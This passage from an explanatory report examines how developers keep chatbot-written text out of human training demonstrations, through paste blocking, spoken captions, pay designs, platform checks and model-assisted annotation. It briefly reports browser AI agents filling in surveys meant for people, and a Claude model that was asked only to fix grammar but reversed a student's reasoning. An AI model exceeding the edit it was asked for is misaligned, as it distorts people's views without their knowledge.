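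Prolific still suggests presenting a study's instructions as an image, so that answering honestly is easier than opening ChatGPT. Velutharambath and colleagues also recommend using images and blocking paste in studies that need purely human text, but they warn that participants can get around any technical barrier. They add that limiting a task to phones may help because switching between apps is more awkward there, though this helps less as phones gain built-in assistants. The restriction is also less practical for long demonstrations, which few people would want to write on a phone.

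Rilla and colleagues regard blocking paste as a measure against people who copy text to and from a chatbot, but as unreliable against programs that fill in the page themselves. Xu and Malkin's February 2026 tests of such programs, in which each program attempted each version of the survey 30 times, support this view.

| Browser program | Completed with no restrictions | Completed with copy and paste disabled | Completed when asked not to use AI |
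|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| Perplexity's | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Google's | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paste block stopped one program completely and had no effect on the other. The request worked on both, since a program that reads the page also reads the request. In all seven of its completions, Perplexity's program ticked the option saying it couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use AI. A plain request, the cheapest measure, therefore now has a use it didn't have in 2023. But these were consumer products with short instructions, and their makers can change how they behave at any time.

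Some universities impose a stronger restriction by making students take exams in a locked-down browser that blocks other programs. Xu and Malkin propose that crowdwork platforms offer something similar. Nobody seems to have tested this on paid writing tasks, and it would be impractical for demonstrations that require research, because the writer needs to visit other websites.

### Speaking instead of typing

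Another option is to design a task in which a chatbot saves little time. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) did this for image descriptions in *Molmo and PixMo*. They needed detailed captions for Molmo, a family of models that answer questions about images, and the captions couldn't come from another company's model. Written captions had three drawbacks: annotators tend to mention only the most obvious things in a picture, typing long paragraphs is slow, and people can paste in a chatbot's description.

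The researchers had annotators describe each image aloud, guided by seven questions. At first, three people described each image for at least 60 seconds. Later, one person spoke for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and, according to the researchers, just as good. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model that couldn't see the image turned the transcripts into a clean caption. The captions cover 712,000 images and average 196 words, compared with 11 words in COCO, a standard set of typed captions.

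Deitke and colleagues report that speakers gave far more detail in less time, and they call each recording a receipt proving that no image-reading model was involved. But a recording proves only that a person spoke, not where the words came from. The 90-second minimum is probably the better safeguard. It applies however the annotator came up with the description, so a shortcut can't save much time. It also prevents very short descriptions, though annotators can still repeat themselves until the time is up.

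The idea comes from an earlier Google project, *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues, 2019), which had annotators describe about 849,000 images aloud while moving the mouse over whatever they were talking about. The annotators then typed out what they had said. Speaking took 40.4 seconds on average, and typing the same words took 104.3. The typing time included listening to the recording, but the annotators no longer had to think about what to say.

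The project checked effort automatically by comparing each typed transcript with one from speech recognition software and discarding the item if the two differed too much. A careless transcript would fail, but a good one could fail too if the software misheard. These captions averaged only 36.5 words, so speech alone doesn't explain the length of Molmo's captions. Molmo's minimum time and list of questions probably made much of the difference, and some of its captions also merge what three people said.

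Deitke and colleagues tested the spoken captions as training data by replacing them with other captions. The caption score in the table combines the accuracy and completeness of the trained model's own captions, and the last column shows the model's average score on 11 tests of image understanding.

| Captions used in training | Caption score | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9 |
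| Spoken, raw transcripts only | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| Spoken, cleaned by a language model | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| Spoken, both versions | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o for the same images | 52.9 | 77.5 |

The human captions, collected with all this care to keep chatbots out, did about as well as GPT-4o's. In a separate comparison by human judges, the model trained on GPT-4o's captions won 55 percent of the time, excluding ties. These results fit the earlier finding that model-written text can be good training material. The researchers did gain independence from OpenAI's model and knowledge of where their captions came from.

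The experiments don't compare spoken with typed descriptions of the same images, so they can't show how much chatbot use or low effort the method prevented. The cleaned captions are also partly written by a language model. To preserve how people phrase things, a developer would have to train on the raw transcripts, which gave a much lower caption score.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 104,000 videos. Annotators described short clips aloud and then summarized the whole video. The final captions average 924 words, but an image model added details the annotators had left out, so caption length is a poor measure of how much people spoke.

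Both projects used speech only for descriptions and let a language model draft the answers to questions. Speech might suit demonstrations that give advice or explain an idea, but it is a poor way to produce code, tables or algebra. Transcription software also makes more mistakes with some accents and languages, and a voice recording identifies the worker. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which a researcher writes down what the participant says. Cheating would be hard in these sessions, but a researcher would have to be present throughout each one.

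### Employees, volunteers and hired writers

In 2023, more than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote the roughly 15,000 demonstrations in its Dolly dataset. Databricks told them not to use generative AI and not to copy from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain tasks. With so many writers, no single person's habits need dominate the data, as they did in some older crowdsourced datasets. Salaried employees also earn nothing extra by finishing early. But Databricks promised prizes to the top contributors, which gave the most competitive ones a reason to hurry. Dolly's documentation warns that the answers may repeat Wikipedia's errors and that some of the writers weren't native speakers of English.

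OpenAssistant, also from 2023, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and rated one another's work. The project's guidance prohibited ChatGPT answers, partly because of OpenAI's terms of use. Volunteers could not earn more by writing more, though the project did rank them on a leaderboard. Its researchers acknowledged that the most active volunteers wrote a disproportionate share of the messages.

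Aya (2024) took a similar approach in 65 languages, with about 3,000 contributors and 204,000 items. Contributors could write new examples, improve existing ones or review other people's. Because some of the existing examples came from templates or machine translation, a person didn't necessarily write every word. Contributions were again uneven, with a few people writing much of the material in some languages.

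For No Robots (2023), the AI company Hugging Face hired skilled annotators to write 10,000 demonstrations, in categories modelled on InstructGPT's. The name reflects the aim of collecting human-written text, but it isn't evidence that the annotators avoided chatbots.

All four collections postdate ChatGPT, so their age doesn't prove that people wrote them. No published audit appears to have counted the chatbot text in any of them. OpenAssistant would be the easiest to examine, because volunteers often wrote several replies to the same prompt, and chatbot replies would probably resemble one another. Peer review can't show whether a person wrote a text, since reviewers see only the finished text and may well like a fluent chatbot answer.

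Small groups have an advantage over these large projects because the collector gets to know the writers. One researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey prefers an in-house group with regular random checks for this reason. The arrangement for InstructGPT was similar, in that its 40 or so contractors could ask the researchers questions directly. People plausibly cheat less when they know who reads their work, but no experiment on demonstrations has tested this.

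### Does better pay buy better work?

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied how much they paid Mechanical Turk workers to put images in order and solve word puzzles. Workers who earned more did more tasks, but they weren't more accurate. At every pay rate, workers thought their work was worth more than they were paid. The method of payment mattered more than the amount. In the puzzle task, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

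Ho, Slivkins and colleagues tested bonuses for good work in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Bonuses improved results on some tasks, such as proofreading, if they were large enough for workers to notice. They didn't help on tasks where trying harder makes little difference. Effort surely matters when writing a demonstration, so a bonus should discourage shortened and templated answers if someone can judge the quality.

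Both experiments predate chatbots, which could reverse the result because a bonus rewards whatever the grader can see. In the medical summaries, for example, a bonus for keeping key terms would have favoured the workers who cheated. A developer who pays for quality therefore needs a measure that chatbots do poorly on, such as first-hand knowledge or the ability to answer a follow-up question about the text.

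Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing early, unless a tight time limit makes it work like pay per task. Even if a chatbot doesn't raise hourly workers' earnings, it still spares them the effort of writing. Two respondents in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said that workers use chatbots less when the pay is fair, the task is meaningful and there is enough time, which is sensible advice but only their opinion.

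Minimum lengths are a simple defence against overly short demonstrations, but they encourage padding and make using a chatbot more attractive. Suppose a careful writer needs three minutes for 50 words and eight minutes for 200, while a chatbot user needs one minute for either. Raising the minimum from 50 to 200 words increases the time saved by using a chatbot from two minutes to seven. If the collector catches one chatbot-written demonstration in twenty, the penalty needed to deter chatbot use rises from 40 minutes of honest pay to 140. A minimum speaking time avoids this problem because chatbot users must also speak for that long.

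### Checks that platforms sell or provide

Most of these designs don't prevent all chatbot use, so platforms have begun to offer their own monitoring. Prolific's check for free-text questions looks for 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs. It doesn't analyse the text of the answers, so plain vocabulary can't trigger it, as it can with some text detectors. A second check, introduced in February 2026, looks for programs that complete a study without a person.

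Prolific reports that, in its own testing, the free-text check had 98.7 percent precision and a 0.6 percent false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that involved a chatbot. On a help page for participants, Prolific calls the same 98.7 percent "accuracy", which normally means the share of all answers that the check judges correctly.

If the 98.7 percent figure is precision, it applies only to samples where chatbot use is about as common as in the test, because flags are more often wrong where it is rarer. With a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent, precision can reach 98.7 percent only if at least 31 percent of the test answers involved chatbots. Precision would be at most 94 percent in a study where 8 percent of answers involved chatbots, and at most 77 percent where 2 percent did. At 2 percent, at least 23 percent of the flagged answers would be honest.

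Prolific also says that the check will unfairly flag people whose task requires them to consult other sources. That rules the check out for many demonstrations, because careful writers look things up. The check also relies partly on detecting pasting, so blocking copy and paste presumably weakens it.

Prolific reports that its check on automated programs detected all five programs in the company's test. No independent test of either check appears to have been published. Until then, a developer could run a small trial by asking some workers to use a chatbot, others to write unaided and a third group to research the answer online, then counting how many people in each group the check flags.

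### The designs ranked by strength of evidence

The ranking below puts randomized experiments on chatbot use first, then experiments on related questions, then results without a suitable comparison group.

| Design | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request with a warning of monitoring | Randomized experiment with 720 crowdworkers | Can't separate the request from the warning |
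| Disabling copy and paste | Same experiment | Removes a sign of chatbot use; many poor answers in a later survey |
| Showing the source text as an image | Same experiment | Chatbots can now read images |
| Bonuses for quality | Randomized experiments before chatbots | May reward chatbot use |
| Spoken answers | Timings and training results for image captions | No comparison with typed answers |
| Platform checks | The platform's own tests | Flags people who look things up |
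| Employees, volunteers or hired writers | Descriptions by the collectors | No comparison group and no audit |

The indirect request and higher pay by itself don't appear in the table because the experiments found little or no benefit from them.

Designs low in the table are poorly tested, but they may still work well. Spoken answers target the incentive to use a chatbot, while a request not to use one leaves that incentive unchanged, so speech could easily be more effective for tasks that people can do aloud. The experiment at the top of the table used one short task and the chatbots of July 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated it with contractors who write demonstrations for a living.

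## Is it better to allow model help, or to ask for something other than written demonstrations?

In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, chatbots still wrote an estimated 16 percent of the summaries when workers were asked not to use them and the task was set up to make using them harder. A developer can instead allow model help and record it, or have people judge answers that a model wrote. Both approaches suit tasks where a person can check the result. Unaided writing is worth paying for when the developer wants to learn what the writer knows or thinks, because a model's draft tends to replace the writer's own knowledge and views.

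### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT's trainers

OpenAI allowed trainers to use model help when it made ChatGPT. According to its November 2022 post introducing the chatbot (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to "model-written suggestions" for their replies. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form.

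OpenAI didn't disclose how many dialogues the trainers wrote, which model made the suggestions, or how often trainers accepted or edited them, so outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's first demonstration data came from a model. But OpenAI evidently didn't consider unaided writing essential, even before chatbots were widely available.

### Help that made writing slower

Meta published measurements of a similar arrangement in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024). Ten annotators answered 714 questions about images with help from a model, and ten others answered the same questions without it. The model was an unfinished version of Llama 3 that could read images. The annotators with help pressed a button to get a draft, then wrote their own answer in a separate box. They were instructed not to paste the draft. Auditors compared each pair of answers without knowing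 which had been written with help. In the table, the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Type of question | Words, with / without help | Seconds, with / without help | More helpful answer: with / without help | More accurate answer: with / without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 48.5 / 38.3 | 444 / 389 | 24.7% / 24.7% | 17.4% / 13.6% |
| Creative | 42.6 / 42.7 | 335 / 484 | 47.5% / 20.0% | 5.0% / 0% |
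| Text in the image | 43.3 / 26.7 | 289 / 156 | 31.1% / 11.1% | 31.1% / 13.3% |
| Objects | 58.8 / 32.7 | 443 / 213 | 36.9% / 17.4% | 6.5% / 30.4% |
| Whole scene | 90.1 / 48.9 | 551 / 244 | 11.1% / 17.8% | 13.3% / 46.7% |
| Recommendations | 78.5 / 35.4 | 490 / 268 | 15.9% / 27.3% | 6.8% / 13.6% |
| All | 52.7 / 37.9 | 436 / 354 | 26.0% / 22.9% | 15.9% / 15.6% |

Annotators with model help took 23 percent longer and wrote 39 percent more. Many drafts were several paragraphs long, and annotators had to read and verify them before they could start. They had also never used such an assistant before, so some of the delay may disappear with practice. The exception was creative questions, where help saved two and a half minutes per answer and the answers were usually at least as good.

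The overall gain in helpfulness is about 185 wins against 163, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four. The loss of accuracy on objects and scenes is more worrying, although each of those categories had fewer than 50 questions. Wang and colleagues found that annotators had copied the model's made-up details into their answers. The annotators were paid professionals with training and written guidelines, and Meta used annotations from this task to fine-tune Llama 3.

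Model help can also save time. In *Models in the Loop* by Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), annotators wrote questions about a passage and could approve, change or reject a model's suggestions. The suggestions made them more than 30 percent faster. A suggested question is much quicker to check than several paragraphs about a photo, which may explain the difference.

### Letting the model write and the worker check

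Workers' recipes, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction, weakened the natural language inference datasets discussed earlier. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 as the writer instead. The researchers picked MultiNLI items that were ambiguous for a trained classifier, grouped each with four similar ones, and had GPT-3 write new items in the same pattern. Software kept the half of the new items that seemed most likely to be ambiguous for the classifier. Two crowdworkers then labelled each remaining item, and could revise or discard it.

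The resulting dataset had 107,885 items, about a quarter of MultiNLI's size. A classifier trained on it did better on all eight outside tests than one trained on MultiNLI. For example, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 89.3 percent on a test for detecting reliance on shared words. The labels were also harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. A classifier given only the hypothesis picked the right label 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.6 percent for a MultiNLI sample of the same size.

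The gain doesn't prove that GPT-3 writes better items than people do, because the researchers also selected for difficulty and didn't test the steps separately. GPT-3 also introduced its own clues to particular labels, such as the words "second" and "was".

Only 3.54 percent of the final items contained a revision, partly because the researchers kept a revision only if both workers had revised the item. They set this rule because workers who revised freely in pilots often went back to the old formulaic patterns.

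### Why assisted essays resemble one another

When many writers get suggestions from one model, their texts may converge. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers through Upwork to write 300 short essays on ten topics. Each writer wrote some essays alone, some with the pretrained GPT-3, and some with the feedback-tuned InstructGPT. When writing with a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any of the suggestions.

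The writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions, and each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it. The researchers then had another model list each essay's main points and compared the lists using ROUGE-L, the score for shared word sequences used earlier for medical summaries. Average similarity was 15.4 percent for unaided essays, 15.8 percent with GPT-3 and 16.6 percent with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase was statistically significant. Repeats made up 0.9 percent of the five-word phrases in the unaided essays and 2.3 percent in those written with InstructGPT.

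These effects are small, much smaller than the gap between the human and chatbot summaries. The writers' own sentences remained as varied as before, so the similarity came from the model's contributions. The software recorded whether the writer or the model wrote each character, so a developer with such logs could measure the loss of variety and identify the passages responsible. Writers accepted GPT-3's suggestions just as often without a significant loss of variety, which suggests that the choice of assistant also matters. But both models are old, and the chatbots that contractors use today have had feedback training.

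### When an edit changes the meaning

Even light editing by a model may be risky, because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models change more than they are asked to. Three current models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using an expert's comments on each essay. The students had revised their own essays in response to the same comments.

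The students' revisions changed the essays' meaning slightly and in various directions, as measured by software that represents a text's meaning as a point in space. The models' revisions changed it more and mostly in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. Under the minimal-edit instruction, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns, whereas the students changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5 percent.

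Some of the measured movement may reflect style rather than meaning, but changes in meaning are easier to see in individual edits. One student wrote that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Asked to correct only the grammar, a Claude model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

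Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people on Prolific wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it little or not at all, and their essays resembled the unaided ones. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without a chatbot. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

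The researchers randomized access to the chatbot but not how much people used it. People without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the neutrality. Either way, the result is a problem for a developer who pays for opinions, because the developer can't tell from the writers' satisfaction that their views are missing.

### The draft that nobody reads

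When workers are allowed to use a chatbot, they can save effort by checking its drafts carelessly. In the simple model of a shortcut, a worker who has a chatbot do a four-minute task in one minute saves 75 percent of the time. A worker who approves a draft after 12 seconds, when checking it properly takes four minutes, saves 95 percent. Chatbot-written text is also no longer grounds for suspicion, because the rules allow it.

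Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious mistake, and annotators catch 80 percent of the mistakes in the drafts they read. If they read every draft, 20 mistakes remain. If they approve 30 percent of the drafts unread, 44 remain, though the dataset is still labelled "human-reviewed".

Checking drafts is easier to monitor than writing them. A developer can plant mistakes in some drafts and count how many each annotator finds. An annotator who normally catches 80 percent of mistakes would miss five in a row only about one time in 3,000, while one who doesn't read the drafts would miss them all. The test doesn't prove that a person did the checking, because a chatbot may find the same mistakes.

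It also helps to keep both the draft and the final answer, as Meta does, because together they show how often an annotator makes changes. An annotator who rarely changes anything may be careless or may have received good drafts, and the planted mistakes help distinguish the two. Each real correction also provides a comparison without extra labeling, since the annotator has in effect preferred the new version to the draft.

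### How much human writing do developers still buy?

Public reports increasingly describe people as checking training data rather than writing it. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, lists existing Nemotron datasets, other collected data and synthetic data as the sources of the model's SFT data. It mentions no newly commissioned demonstrations, though some of the collected data may still contain human writing. For training on tasks with many steps, an early version of the model located decisions that were likely to fail, and the developers then generated corrected continuations.

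Native speakers earned 2 dollars per item for checking samples from *UPDESH* (2025), a synthetic instruction dataset in 13 Indic languages. They flagged one of 500 items for problematic content, which is little evidence of whether the other answers were correct or sounded natural.

Developers still use some human-written answers. Meta collected them for questions about images, and Mercor's contractors wrote them for demanding tasks, both areas where a developer has reason to doubt its own model. But no large AI company appears to have published how many human-written demonstrations it uses for its current models, so their share of all demonstrations is unknown, as is whether it is rising or falling.

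### Is judging a safer job to hand out?

Comparing model answers takes about a third as long as writing a demonstration, and Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 partly because its annotators could achieve more by comparing answers. OpenAI also wrote in its ChatGPT post that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the demonstrator knows. A model that writes its own candidate answers is less likely to learn to state facts it doesn't know. But annotators' biases affect which answers they prefer. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

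Careless judging is fairly easy to catch. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort sentence segments from scientific abstracts into five categories. After each batch of 50 abstracts, the researchers labelled ten themselves, looked for workers who disagreed with these labels or with the majority, and removed those whose work seemed careless. The workers reached 81.5 percent accuracy with 20 labels per segment and the best way of combining them.

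GPT-4 alone reached 83.6 percent, so a worker who had copied its labels would have passed these checks. Copying would also have removed the benefit of asking people. When He and colleagues added GPT-4's label to the workers' labels, the best method reached 87.5 percent, because people were better at recognizing findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories.

Agreement between a person and a model is stronger evidence when they judge independently. If each is right 80 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 percent of items and are right on 94 percent of those (0.64 / 0.68). If the person copies the model, they agree on every item and are right only 80 percent of the time, though the perfect agreement looks like strong confirmation. This gives OpenAI a practical reason to forbid its raters to use AI.

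Openly showing annotators a model's suggestions can have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective questions, suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and shifted their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels to test a model, its F1 score on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than with unassisted labels. Meta had better results on a more clear-cut task, classifying comments on social media. Suggestions saved annotators 12 percent of their time, and accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

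The cost argument also favors model judges over human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human judgments, at an estimated $1.30 each, with synthetic ones at 1 to 2 cents. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones about helpfulness. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind, and another model judged the results.

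At equal cost, the human data never did better than the synthetic data. On helpfulness, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. On summarization, it never matched the best synthetic result. Among the human sources, comparisons inferred from Reddit votes left every model worse than before training, while comparisons by annotators with explicit guidelines kept improving the models as the budget grew. The experiment tested judgments, not commissioned demonstrations, and larger models may respond differently.

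### When unaided writing is worth paying for

The best argument for unaided writing is that choosing among a model's answers can't add what the model hardly ever produces. If a model gives a useful answer one time in 1,000, that answer has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing among four candidates. Even among 100 candidates, more than anyone would read, the chance is under 10 percent. A person who knows the answer can write it down. A judge could in principle reject all four candidates, but that wouldn't show what was missing.

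This makes unaided text the right choice for personal experience, humour, contested opinions and local knowledge, and for the reference answers in a test, which model help would bias. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 120 researchers who answered the question said that model help is never acceptable in crowdsourcing. A common reason was that anyone satisfied with a model's output has no need to pay a crowd for it. That reason is convincing for studies of human behaviour, but it overlooks tasks in which the person corrects the model's output.

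Languages with little written material are a harder case. Three respondents thought chatbot use was especially harmful there, while five considered model help acceptable where data is scarce. Both views can be right, because native speakers may produce far more usable text by correcting drafts, but if the drafts sound like translated English, many corrected answers will too. A developer would need at least some unaided answers to tell whether this was happening.

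### When disclosed help gives better data

For most other demonstrations, the case for permitted help is stronger. Some contractors will use a chatbot even if the developer forbids it, and allowing it at least lets the developer keep the control over model-written text that it would lose if they hid their use. In the survey, 61 of 120 respondents accepted model help in some circumstances. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving examples of what is allowed, asking which tool people used and for what, and keeping light records of their activity.

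The case for allowing model help is clearest in mathematics and code, because a program can often test the answer and because, in most of Ren and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on model-written solutions did better than those trained on human ones. For factual advice, model drafts make sense if the annotator knows the subject or has a reliable source to check against. The accuracy losses in Meta's experiment suggest that drafts are risky where the model sees or knows too little. For creative tasks, a draft may improve a single answer, but a developer who wants a varied collection should first compare the aided answers with unaided ones.

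Respondents most often accepted using a model to polish language, which 22 of them named. This would help people who write in a second language, whose text detectors may treat unfairly even when they write without help. Given the results of Abdulhai and colleagues, though, the writer should, as a safeguard, see and approve each change separately rather than receive a clean new version.

No published experiment appears to have compared banning model help with allowing it on the same demonstration task, so it is uncertain whether permission makes people more honest. Permission gives workers less reason to hide the help, but it doesn't reduce their incentive to skip the work. A worker with an approved assistant can still paste in a different chatbot's answer and claim to have corrected the assistant's draft.

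A single prompt may call for both methods. When a tenant asks about a deposit, a model can draft the legal steps and a lawyer can check them against the statute. Before seeing the draft, the lawyer should write down what landlords usually say in reply and which argument tends to settle the matter.
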